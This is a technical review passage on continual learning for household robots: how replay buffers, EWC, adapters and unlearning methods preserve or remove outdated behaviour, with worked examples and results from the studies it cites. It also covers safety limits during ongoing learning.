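They tested two learning programs, PlaNet and DreamerV2 (an earlier version of DreamerV3). Both mastered the original task and failed after the change. With the full buffer, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at the first target. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, it predicted that reward correctly but made wrong predictions for the rest of the space, because its new data came almost entirely from the small zone.

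*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows the same dilemma in DreamerV2. With a large buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first target, although the true value was 1. With a small buffer, it predicted about 1 but completely forgot the reward at the second target.

The prediction of 2.5 matters because it is higher than the 2 available elsewhere, so the arm has no reason to change its goal. If the model simply averages its records and a fraction $x$ of those from the first target are stale, it predicts

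$$4x + 1(1-x) = 1 + 3x$$

The prediction is 2.5 when half the records are stale, and it drops below 2 only when fewer than a third are. New data from the zone will eventually bring it below 2, but a buffer that deletes its oldest records first also loses the data about the second target as this happens.

In a grid world with only 256 states, the largest buffers did make both predictions good enough for a time. Performance came close to the best possible, then declined as the remaining old data disappeared. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues avoid the dilemma in these tests by deleting only old records that are close to new ones.

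These tests are deliberately artificial, since a real robot could usually leave the hall and check the kitchen dock. But when Wan and colleagues let the arm train everywhere again, the programs that had kept their full buffers still performed poorly, so new experience alone didn't quickly overcome the effect of the old data.

#### Replaying surprising moments more often

A program can also keep every record and change how often it replays each one. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) give each moment the priority

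$$p_i = c\,b^{v_i} + (|L_i|+\epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

Here $v_i$ counts how often the program has replayed the moment, $L_i$ is the world model's error on it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With the paper's settings of $c = 10{,}000$ and $b = 0.7$, the first term starts at 10,000 and falls to about 8 after twenty replays. New moments therefore dominate replay, but after many replays a moment's priority depends mostly on how badly the model predicts it.

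Curious Replay was tested on three simulated tasks in which a restriction on the robot's movement disappeared partway through training. Some time after the change, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 with uniform sampling. In another test, the background image changed and later changed back. Curious Replay adapted faster to the new image and did just as well as uniform sampling when the original returned, so its focus on new data hadn't made it forget.

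In both tests, the old data probably stayed mostly true. Removing a restriction opens up new positions, and a new background makes the two situations easy to tell apart. Kauvar and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for changed rewards, and judging by its formula, it could struggle with them. Once the model has learned that the hall dock charges slowly, its error on the old records of fast charging becomes large, so the program would replay those records more often.

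The "weighted by error" column in the walker table shows the opposite approach, which gives less weight to badly predicted moments. It scored about the same as ordinary replay in every condition. A likely reason is that the model predicts new moments worst just after a change, so this method gives less weight to the data most needed to update the model. A large error can mean that either the record or the model is out of date, and the error alone doesn't show which.

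Replaying a better mix of old experience doesn't solve this problem either. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists interference from past data when rewards or goals change as a limitation of its selective replay methods.

### When old and new demonstrations disagree

In behaviour cloning, the robot has no reward signal to indicate that an old action has become wrong. It learns to reproduce the mixture of actions in its training data, so that mixture determines how often it repeats the outdated behaviour.

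Suppose the family's instruction has always been "put the cleaning fluid away". After the robot picks up the bottle, the old demonstrations move it down towards the cupboard under the sink, and the new ones move it up towards the top shelf. The kitchen looks the same in both. Let $f$ be the replay frequency and $s$ the share of the buffer that comes from the old version of the task. In the training data for this situation, the new action has a weight of $1-f$ and the old one a weight of $fs$. If the policy moves the bottle down with probability $q$, its average loss is

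$$L(q) = -(1-f)\ln(1-q) - fs\ln q$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac{fs}{1-f+fs}$$

At a replay frequency of 0.2, the policy takes the old action 20% of the time if the buffer holds only the old bottle task. If the buffer instead holds five tasks in equal shares, including this one, $s$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. A robot that puts away one bottle a day would then put it within the toddler's reach about once every three weeks.

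The share can rise again later. Suppose the program stores the new version as a separate task, and the robot goes on to learn the coffee machine. The coffee demonstrations contain nothing about the bottle, so all the training data on it now comes from the buffer, where the two versions have equal quotas:

| What the robot is learning | Bottle recordings in the buffer | Old action |
|---|---|---|
| The new place for the bottle | Old version only, filling the buffer | 20% |
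| The new place for the bottle | Old version, one of five equal tasks | 5% |
| The coffee machine | Both versions, with equal quotas | 50% |
| The coffee machine | Both versions, 500 old recordings for every 50 new | 91% |

The last row shows what reservoir sampling would produce if the family had recorded 500 demonstrations of the old version and 50 of the new one. In the last two cases, replay frequency affects how quickly the old behaviour returns but not the share it eventually reaches. The family might correct the robot, see it obey for weeks, and then find the bottle back under the sink after an update meant only to teach it to make coffee.

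*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* describes replay as bringing the training data closer to the distribution over all tasks seen so far. So if one of those tasks is outdated, replay restores its old behaviour too.

#### What the calculation assumes

These percentages assume that the camera images, instruction and joint readings are indistinguishable in the two versions. The network must also train long enough to match the mixture, since a policy that starts with the old behaviour will initially use it more often. Both versions must supply the same number of training examples per recording at the point where they diverge, and the robot must choose actions with the probabilities it has learned. A policy that always took the most likely action would never choose an old action with a 5% share, but might switch back to it entirely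 once that share passed 50%.

A policy trained with squared error can output only one movement, so it learns a weighted average of the old and new ones. If the old demonstrations move the bottle down by 10 cm and the new ones move it up by 10 cm, the policy moves it up by 9 cm when old demonstrations make up 5% of the training data. At 50%, it doesn't move the bottle at all.

Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) found a similar compromise in *Same State, Different Task*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to hold a simulated pendulum at two goal angles in turn, +90 and −90 degrees. An agent that replayed both tasks from a shared buffer, with no information about which goal applied, learned to hold the pendulum at zero, halfway between the goals, and so achieved neither. They call this interference rather than forgetting, because a policy that receives the same input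 for both tasks cannot satisfy both.

### How instructions and visible context remove the conflict

If the new demonstrations come with the instruction "put the cleaning fluid on the top shelf" and the old ones say "under the sink", the policy can learn both actions because the inputs differ, and $q$ can fall to zero for the new instruction. Visible context can also distinguish old demonstrations from new ones. If a stair gate or a high chair appears in all the new recordings and none of the old ones, the network can learn to use the top shelf when a child lives in the house.

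Replay can be very effective when each record is linked to its task. Kessler and colleagues tested agents on five simulated mazes that often looked alike at the start. An agent with a shared buffer had a median score of 0.01 out of 1. An agent that also replayed all its old data, but had a separate buffer and separate outputs for each maze, scored 0.99.

Identifying the current task can be difficult in a home. Kessler and colleagues' method, OWL, keeps separate outputs for each task without replaying old ones, and can choose between outputs by trying one and checking how well it predicts the rewards. Its median score was 0.59 when it chose this way and 0.85 when the experimenters specified the maze. A household robot that used trial and error to learn where the cleaning fluid belongs might first put it in the wrong place.

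A visible difference also helps only if the network learns to use it. In Du and colleagues' real-robot experiment, the three jars had the same shape but different labels and lid textures. At least one of these features was always visible to the camera on the robot's hand, so the right action was always clear from the image. Even so, a random buffer large enough to preserve the first jar's movement kept the robot from learning the second properly. Du and colleagues suggest that the network probably represented the jars alike at first, because the features that distinguish them are separate from the parts the robot uses to open them.

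Written instructions didn't fully solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to fold a sweater to the left, to the right and upwards, with a written instruction for each. Random replay improved retention, but the robot had trouble learning the second fold and still forgot earlier ones after learning the third. Replaying more of the moments where the folds conflicted raised final success by a factor of 1.7. None of the folds had become outdated, so the experiment shows that conflicting actions are hard to keep apart, but it didn't measure how often a robot would return to an outdated one.

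A new instruction also leaves the old skill in place. If a grandparent asks the robot to put the bottle under the sink, it may do so perfectly. If the family keeps saying "put it away", the old recordings still conflict with the new ones unless somebody relabels or removes them.

#### Keeping preferences outside the network

Some robots avoid retraining by storing preferences as text. The network needs only the skill of carrying a bottle, and a written note specifies where the bottle goes. *CarryOn* (2026) tested this on a real robot that made sandwiches. A user stated a dietary preference in one conversation, revised it in another, and then asked for a sandwich. The robot's planner chose correctly in 20 of 24 subtasks after the revision. The old preference may not have caused all four errors, because the score also counts other mistakes in the task.

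Text records can become outdated too, but deleting them, like clearing a replay buffer, discards information that may become useful again. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) considers a resident who falls ill for a week and leaves a laptop on the bedroom desk instead of in a backpack. When the illness returned, robots that had kept their history were better at finding things, mostly because they reused old sightings. These robots consulted their records to decide where to search, so an outdated sighting might send them to the bedroom unnecessarily. An outdated demonstration in a replay buffer changes the policy itself, and the robot can act on it without anyone seeing which recording was responsible.

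## Do rehearsal-free methods avoid outdated behaviour, and how can it be removed?

Rehearsal-free methods can preserve outdated behaviour, such as putting the cleaning fluid under the sink, even though the robot has no replay buffer of old recordings to retrain on. They are designed to preserve old behaviour, and most can't distinguish what people still want from what they don't. Behaviour stored in the weights is also harder to remove than a file.

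### How old behaviour survives without recordings

Suppose one weight $\theta$ sets how the robot's hand moves after it picks up the bottle. At −1 the hand moves down 10 cm towards the cupboard, and at +1 it moves up 10 cm towards the top shelf. Earlier training left the weight at −1. The family now demonstrates the top shelf, and EWC adds its penalty for changing important weights:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda F}{2}(\theta+1)^2$$

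Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{1-\lambda F}{1+\lambda F}$$

| Penalty strength $\lambda F$ | Weight | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Moves up 10 cm |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | Moves up 6 cm |
| 1 | 0.0 | Stays where it is |
| 4 | −0.6 | Moves down 6 cm |

Training for longer doesn't help, because these are the lowest points of the loss. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help either if the program averages the loss over them. The penalty may even be strongest for the most consistent habits, because halving the spread of the old movements quadruples $F$ if the program estimates the policy's noise from the demonstrations.

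A person can delete a recording from a buffer, but EWC's importance values have no separate entry for the bottle's destination. If the program keeps separate importance values for each task, it could drop the penalty for the bottle task, but this would also remove the grasp's protection. In practice, EWC may do little to preserve either the grasp or the destination. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, EWC barely reduced π0's forgetting, so at those settings it would probably have done little to preserve outdated behaviour.

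Distillation copies old errors more directly, because it uses the old model's outputs as training targets. Given a new picture of the bottle, the old model still outputs "down 10 cm". If the program minimises squared error and gives this output the same weight as the new demonstration, the new model learns their average, which is to keep the hand still. A designer could leave pictures of the bottle out of the distillation, but only if someone knew that the bottle task had changed.

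With CLARE, the old behaviour can survive in a frozen adapter. The router picks the adapter whose training data looked most like the current scene, without considering which adapter is newer or whether its action is still right. If the family still says "put the cleaning fluid away" and the kitchen looks the same, the discriminators for the old and new behaviours have learned from nearly identical features of the moment when the robot must choose where to put the bottle. Small accidental differences between the discriminators could then decide where it goes.

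CLARE might not treat the correction as a new task. If most of each new demonstration looks like the old ones, the average z-score could stay below the threshold of 2.5 that Römer and colleagues used in simulation. Most layers would then reuse the old adapters, and only the earliest layer would get a new one. These are predictions from CLARE's design, since its experiments never replaced an old task with a corrected version.

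On-policy reinforcement learning would respond to a changed reward, but only once the robot tried the new place. If the policy puts the bottle on the top shelf in 1% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail, and the robot learns nothing from that group. The robot might need a few new demonstrations to get started.

### Skills that seem lost can return quickly

Even when a robot stops showing an old behaviour, its weights may still contain much of it. The evidence is the simulated experiment in which Huihan Liu and colleagues retrained π0's vision and language part on a task it had seemingly forgotten after learning another. The table gives the training needed to regain peak success, as a share of the original training:

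| LIBERO suite | π0 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

π0 trained on each task for 10,000 steps, so it recovered in roughly 620 to 1,050 steps.

The researchers also swapped parts between the versions of π0 from before and after the later task. Combining the later vision and language part with the earlier action part lowered success on the old task more than the opposite combination did. Both combinations did better than the fully updated model, so each part had kept something useful. Similarly, a household robot could keep the downward movement in its action part after it stopped using that movement for the bottle.

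The experiment shows that a low score doesn't prove erasure, but it doesn't measure how much of the old skill survived. π0 had practised more of the same suite by the time it relearned the task than when it first learned it, and that extra practice could account for some of the speed. A better comparison would be a π0 that had learned the later task but never the earlier one. The small transformer's slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. On three suites, relearning took longer than learning had the first time, which suggests that the network had become harder to train.

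The experiment didn't try to remove a behaviour, and the retraining used all the old demonstrations, so it doesn't show that an outdated habit would return by itself or after one grandparent put the bottle under the sink. But a manufacturer that claimed to have erased the habit could run a similar test by retraining a copy of the robot on some old recordings and checking whether the copy learned faster than a robot with no earlier training on them.

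### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone must know or have kept | What else the robot may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old recordings | Which recordings show the outdated behaviour | Useful movements in the same recordings |
| Relabel old recordings | The right instruction or action for each | Little, if the new labels are correct |
| Delete old samples near new ones | A reliable measure of which situations are alike | Valid data from similar situations |
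| Delete or block an adapter | Which adapters produce the behaviour | Other tasks that use the same adapters |
| Unlearn in the weights | Examples to forget and examples to keep | Unrelated skills |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | A saved model and the data from later training | Later skills whose data is gone |

Changing the recordings has no effect on the robot until it trains again.

### Deleting or relabelling recordings

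Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, measured the effect of deleting stored corrections in a simple simulation. A robot carried objects through one of two gaps in a wall, and scripted users took turns correcting it. A quarter of each training batch came from stored corrections by earlier users. One user then left, and all the remaining users preferred the other gap. Further training reduced the habit the robot had learned from the departed user to 15% of its original size, but no lower. Also deleting that user's stored corrections reduced it to 2%.

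It isn't always clear which recordings to delete. Using a log of training updates, Pathak and Krishna identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, their method ranked each user's influence on a behaviour no better than counting that user's corrections.

Deleting a whole recording also removes parts that are still correct, such as the grasp. Someone could instead cut each recording before the arm turns towards the sink. Many policies predict several movements at once, so the cut would have to come well before the turn. For example, a policy that predicts 50 steps at 30 steps a second would start learning the turn 1.7 seconds before it happened.

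Relabelling keeps more of the data. If someone changes the old instruction from "put the cleaning fluid away" to "put the cleaning fluid under the sink", the old recordings no longer conflict with the new ones, and the robot can still use the old place when asked. Changing the recorded actions is harder. A program can't just reverse a downward movement, because the next image still shows the arm lower down. In dark experience replay, the program would also have to delete the old model's saved outputs, or training would continue to make the robot's model match them.

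#### When corrections contain the old behaviour

Deleting one person's recordings may not be enough, because the robot's old behaviour can also appear in other people's corrections. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, some users took full control of the robot and others only nudged it. A nudge of strength $\alpha$ records the action

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{user}}$$

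Suppose a grandparent has taught the robot to move the bottle down by 10 cm, and a parent who wants the bottle to go up by 10 cm nudges the robot with a strength of 0.3. The recorded action is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10, or −4 cm, so the parent's correction still teaches the robot to move the bottle down, even after someone deletes all the grandparent's recordings.

Pathak and Krishna tried to fix this by taking the action of a robot retrained without the removed user and adding the logged nudge to it. In the example, the nudge was +6 cm, so if the retrained robot would have kept the bottle level, the relabelled action is +6 cm. But a parent correcting that robot with the same strength would have produced only +3 cm. The logged nudge was larger because the grandparent's habit was further from what the parent wanted.

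In the simulation, this relabelling removed only part of the error, because the removed user had also changed which situations the other users corrected. When users took full control, the researchers could remove one user's influence almost perfectly, so a household that expects to revise its robot's habits may do better to take full control when correcting the robot than to nudge it.

### Removing old samples only near new ones

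The LoFo ("local forgetting") buffer of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues deletes stale data without anyone having to label it. It needs a way to measure which situations are close together, so a network $f$ first learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. For a state $s$, the next state $s'$ and a set of other states $\bar s$, training minimises

$$\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s}\lVert f(s)-f(\bar s)\rVert^2\Big)^2$$

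The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second keeps non-neighbouring states apart by an amount that depends on $\beta$. The network learns from random movements at the start and then stays fixed.

When a new sample arrives, the program finds all stored samples within a set distance of it. If their number has reached a limit, the program deletes the oldest one before adding the new sample. With a limit of 100, about 100 new visits to the hall charging dock would replace every old record of that dock, while records of the kitchen dock would remain. An ordinary buffer would keep some of the old hall records until it had replaced nearly all its contents.

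The researchers tested LoFo on tasks where the reward drops in one place and the robot can collect new data only there. In a task where a weak car climbs a hill, the program adapted almost perfectly with about 30,000 samples stored by LoFo, but failed to adapt with the best ordinary buffer, which kept all 4.5 million. In the small grid world, LoFo needed about 25,600 samples, compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer. With the simulated arm, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target and retained what it had learned about the other target.

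DreamerV2 trains on sequences, so deleting individual moments would leave gaps. The program instead keeps the sequence and blanks out its old rewards, so the model can still learn from the recorded motion. Similarly, a household robot should forget where the bottle used to go without forgetting how to grasp it.

All these tests changed only the reward. If the robot's motors or surroundings changed, the distances between states could change too, and the network that measures them would need retraining. Random movements covered these small environments well but would explore a kitchen poorly.

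LoFo would raise further problems in the bottle example. New demonstrations of the top shelf would gradually replace old samples from the moment of the grasp, where the two versions conflict. But the new demonstrations would never come near the cupboard, so the last part of the old movement would stay in the buffer. If the robot's hand drifted downwards, the robot might follow that movement to the end. If the distance measure ignored instructions, LoFo could also delete recordings of other tasks at the same counter.

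### Deleting or blocking an adapter

If the old bottle routine has its own adapters, a program can delete them and their discriminators without retraining, as in the carer's case. Blocking the adapters also stops the routine but can be reversed, which suits a family whose grandchild is only visiting.

The robot also needs a replacement for any adapter that is deleted. CLARE's router can't reject every adapter, so if no newer version of the bottle task exists, it will select the adapter for whichever task looks most similar. Deleting an adapter can't remove behaviour that the base model learned during pretraining.

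Deleting an adapter does much more damage when tasks share it. In the experiment where Römer and colleagues raised the sharing threshold to 20, the policy had six layers that could hold adapters. The first task added one adapter to each layer, and each of the nine later tasks added at least one more, so the policy needed at least 15 and ended up with 16. Nearly every later task must therefore have relied on the first task's adapters in most layers, and deleting those adapters would probably have damaged all ten skills.

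### Unlearning in the weights

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which trains the policy to do worse on the examples it should forget. This goal doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, so many wrong movements satisfy it equally well.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to remove a specific failure. A robot closes its gripper on empty air, then carries on as if it were holding the object. Their method, SOUL, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the policy's internal activity into features of which only a few are active at once. It picks five features that are most active in these failures ($F$) and five that are most active in clean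 successes ($R$), each tied to a region of the image, then trains a LoRA update to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\Big[\tfrac15\sum_{j\in F} z_j^2\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\Big[\tfrac15\sum_{j\in R} z_j\Big]$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$. These are the simulated results, in percent of attempts:

| Policy | OpenVLA: acts on a false state | OpenVLA: task success | π0.5: acts on a false state | π0.5: task success |
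|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 26.0 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| SOUL | 44.0 | 58.0 | 22.9 | 54.3 |

Gradient ascent nearly destroyed both policies and made the failure more common. SOUL preserved 89% of the previously good behaviour, and in 50 attempts on a real arm it raised clean success by an average of 20 percentage points. But the failure still occurred in about a third of simulated attempts. SOUL also needs labelled failures and successes, and a map of the objects in each image. An outdated habit could be harder to isolate this way, because the old bottle routine was once a success and shares most of its movements with the new one.

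*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) uses three sets of examples: behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and similar cases that must not change. For the bottle, the similar cases might include putting sponges under the sink. The method trains the policy to match the old model's outputs only on the examples to keep, and to differ from them on the examples to forget. With OpenVLA, task success was 78% after this training and 40% after gradient ascent, and the rate of unsafe behaviour was 5% for both.

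Some of that behaviour returned without any retraining when Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the weights to four bits each, as a manufacturer might do to fit a model on a robot. The unsafe rate rose to 8% for VLA-Forget and 16% for gradient ascent. The researchers don't claim that their method guarantees erasure, and they warn that repeated requests could gradually damage the policy.

#### Changing the behaviour without removing its traces

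A real-robot experiment separates these two outcomes. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, including 30 in which the arm released the cup in the wrong place and toppled it. One remedy, which they call redirecting, finds where the bad demonstrations diverge and trains the policy towards actions from similar good ones.

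With a small policy called ACT, the redirected robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 20 of 20 for a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations, a difference small enough to be chance. But a membership inference attack still identified the removed demonstrations perfectly. The edited policy's error on them was only 40% as large as the error of policies that had never trained on them, so it could still predict the movements it no longer made.

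Gradient ascent had the opposite effect in one training run but not in two others. In that run, the attack did little better than it did against a retrained policy, but the robot's actions moved further from that policy's. Li and colleagues also compared the edited ACT policies with 19 retrained ones on actions and traces together, and every edited policy differed more from the group than any retrained policy did.

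A redirected policy might be good enough for the cleaning fluid, as long as later training didn't bring back the old movement. It wouldn't satisfy a carer who wanted her data erased.

Related work studies unlearning in other kinds of learners. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) aims to make language-model agents forget poisoned or deprecated action sequences but still complete the task, which is close to what the family wants from its robot. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees by adding noise during learning. It builds on an algorithm for problems with a limited set of states, so its guarantees don't apply to a VLA that learns from camera images.

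### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

As with the carer's request, the manufacturer can also return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the robot learned the behaviour, and repeat the later training without the unwanted data.

The order of that training matters. Pathak and Krishna compared each retrained robot with one that had never interacted with the removed user. They measured the difference in units of the typical difference between runs with different random seeds. When users had taken full control, repeating the remaining sessions in their original order left a difference of 0.91, as close as chance variation allows. Mixing all the remaining corrections into one training run left a difference of 1.30, even in a version of the experiment where no user's corrections could influence another's. Repeating the sessions in a random order also gave worse results than the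 original order.

Order matters especially for outdated behaviour because it shows which correction is latest. If a parent first taught the robot to use the cupboard and later the top shelf, mixing the two sets of corrections would lose that information. Repeating the sessions in order would preserve it, but the older corrections would still have to be removed if they kept influencing later training through the buffer.

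The manufacturer therefore needs the checkpoint, the remaining data and an ordered record of the training. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of π0.5 takes up over 6 GB, more than six times the size of Zhu and colleagues' buffer of one-armed demonstrations. If only a LoRA update with 100 million weights changes between tasks, each checkpoint takes up about 0.2 GB.

A robot that has deleted its recordings can still go back to the checkpoint, but it can't use them to relearn the later tasks. If it learned to use the coffee machine after it learned where to put the bottle, the family would have to demonstrate the coffee machine again.

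## Does a robot stay safe as it learns, and how can that be checked?

A robot can finish a task and still be dangerous. It might close the dishwasher door hard enough to break a child's fingers, or swing a pan past someone's face on the way to the cupboard. It can also fail safely, for example by stopping with a bottle still in its hand. Success rates and NBT don't measure safety, so a robot that scores 0.90 before and after an update might still have become faster or rougher.

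Limits on force, speed and distance from people therefore need their own measure. Researchers usually add a cost, which works like a second reward that the robot has to keep low. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine this with continual learning. With a single cost, a robot learning task $\tau$ should find the policy $\pi$ that maximises its expected reward $V^{\tau}_\pi$ while satisfying

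$$V^{\kappa}_\pi \ge V^{\kappa}_{\pi^*_\kappa} - \epsilon \;\text{ for every earlier task } \kappa, \qquad C^{\kappa}_\pi \le d^{\kappa} \;\text{ for every earlier task and the new one}$$

Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy from when the robot learned task $\kappa$, $\epsilon$ is the loss of skill that people will tolerate, $C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is its limit. The first condition restricts forgetting. The second requires the robot to stay within the cost limit on old tasks and on the new task, even while learning it.

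Because $C$ is an average, this is a soft limit. If a robot may exceed its safe speed for an average of one second a day, it could stay within that speed for 99 days and then exceed it for 100 seconds on the next. Coursey and colleagues study only soft limits and leave hard ones, which a robot must never break, as an open problem.

### Do robots forget their limits?

Coursey and colleagues built three simulated tests in which the task or the robot's body changes but the safety limit doesn't:

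- A two-legged "cheetah" earns rewards for running but must not exceed 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back.
- A four-legged "ant" loses two legs at a time and has a limit of 2.6 metres per second.
- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its target, and the cost depends on how far the mug tips.

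The study compared eight versions of on-policy reinforcement learning, with five random seeds each. The table leaves out one version that resembles CPPO-PID. CPO and CPPO-PID are designed to keep the cost below a limit but have no protection against forgetting. EWC and replay protect earlier skills but don't take the cost into account. The last two methods combine EWC with the cost. Forgetting is measured as the drop in performance when a task returns, divided by the performance the robot gained by learning that task.

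| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |
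| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |

No method preserved both the robot's skills and its safety limits in every test. Safe EWC came closest on the cheetah. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward, then uses EWC to protect what the robot learned from the combined signal. This reduced the cost by 95% compared with ordinary learning. The reward also fell, which was partly unavoidable because the cheetah earns more by running faster. With the same penalty, the arm succeeded only 14% of the time, and an arm that rarely reaches the button has few chances to tip the mug.

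Replay's few safety violations on the cheetah have a similar explanation, since a robot that runs badly rarely breaks a speed limit. On the other two tests, the replay program ran out of memory. Coursey and colleagues treat this as a weakness of replay itself, but the way they implemented it is a more likely cause. The 105 numbers that describe the ant at each of eight million steps would take up only about 3.4 GB, and their computer had 256 GB.

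The clearest sign of forgotten limits came from CPO on the arm. The cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the arm still had to avoid the mug in the same way, and it jumped again when the button task returned later. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot its limit. The first jump could mean that the arm had never learned to avoid a mug while reaching for a button. The second is better evidence because the arm had practised that by then. Safe EWC showed no such jumps on the arm, but in another comparison it also broke its limit more often just after a change. A robot may therefore need the closest supervision when it starts something new.

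Cost-Fisher EWC, one of the unsuccessful ideas, is meant to make the weights behind unsafe behaviour easier to change. It divides each moment's contribution to a weight's importance by one plus that moment's safety cost. On the cheetah, its safety cost was almost as high as plain EWC's. Each moment there has a safety cost of zero or one, so speeding only halves a moment's contribution. Making a weight easier to change also doesn't push it towards safer behaviour.

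Coursey and colleagues also tried adding Safe EWC's penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched plain EWC's to the last reported digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it may have had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number by the time the program computes its gradients, so adding it to the loss wouldn't change any weight.

The experiments show that protecting a skill does not automatically protect the limit that came with it. These robots learned from scratch by trial and error in simulation, so the results don't show how often a VLA trained on demonstrations would forget a limit. The costs on the arm also varied enormously between runs and tasks.

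### When an old instruction triggers a newer goal

A robot can also stay within every speed and force limit while doing something nobody asked for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "instruction takeover" in *Beyond Expert Replay*. They taught a VLA called QwenVLA to put a bowl on a stove, then taught it to put the bowl on top of a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames from the stove task. Before learning the second task, two separately trained versions followed the stove instruction in 43 and 39 of 50 attempts. Afterwards, given the same instruction, they put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50.

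A success rate would count these attempts as ordinary failures, as if the robot had dropped the bowl. But in a home, a robot with this fault might put a plastic container on a hot stove when somebody asked for it on the counter. This is the reverse of the problem with conflicting demonstrations, where old recordings disturb a new habit.

#### Why replaying the same frames more often doesn't help

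Doubling the number of replayed frames in each update didn't stop the takeover. The explanation is that 100 frames leave out most of the scenes the robot meets while doing the old task. Let $S$ be a set of scenes that never appear in the training data together with the old instruction. Suppose two policies $f$ and $g$ differ only in how they respond to that instruction in those scenes. Their expected losses over the training data $P$ are then identical:

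$$\mathbb{E}_P[L(f(o,\ell),y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[L(g(o,\ell),y)]$$

where $o$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $y$ the correct output. One policy could carry the bowl to the stove and the other to the cabinet, and the loss wouldn't favour either. Replaying the stored frames more often doesn't add any of the missing combinations. The network may still generalise correctly, but nothing in the training checks whether it does.

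Measurements from the two training runs support this. The policy's response to the old instruction changed 22 times as much on frames outside the buffer as on frames inside it in one run, and 68 times as much in the other, although all the frames came from the same demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues' smallest buffers worked much better, but they held complete episodes, which cover a task from start to finish, and the tasks used different objects.

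#### Asking the old model what it would do

The remedy, Cross-Instruction Anchoring (XIA), adds these steps to ordinary replay:

1. Before the robot learns a new task, save a frozen copy of the current policy as a teacher.
2. Take up to 1,000 frames from the new demonstrations and pair each with a randomly chosen old instruction.
3. During training, give the teacher and the new policy the same pairs, and penalise the new policy for responding differently.

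The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cross}}$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ covers the new demonstrations and the buffer, $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the average difference from the teacher, and $\alpha$ is 1. For example, the program shows the teacher a picture from the cabinet task with the instruction to use the stove. The teacher still heads for the stove, and the new policy learns to do the same. This is Learning without Forgetting with the instruction swapped, and it suits tasks that share a scene.

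With 100 stored frames per task, XIA raised average final success across three LIBERO suites from 52.7% to 71.5% for QwenVLA, from 82.5% to 89.0% for π0.5, and from 72.5% to 92.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. QwenVLA did worse than with ordinary replay when the new task's instruction was used instead of an old one, so the gain didn't come just from copying the old model. Adding EWC to replay brought QwenVLA to 65.9%, which is surprisingly good given how little EWC alone helped other VLAs.

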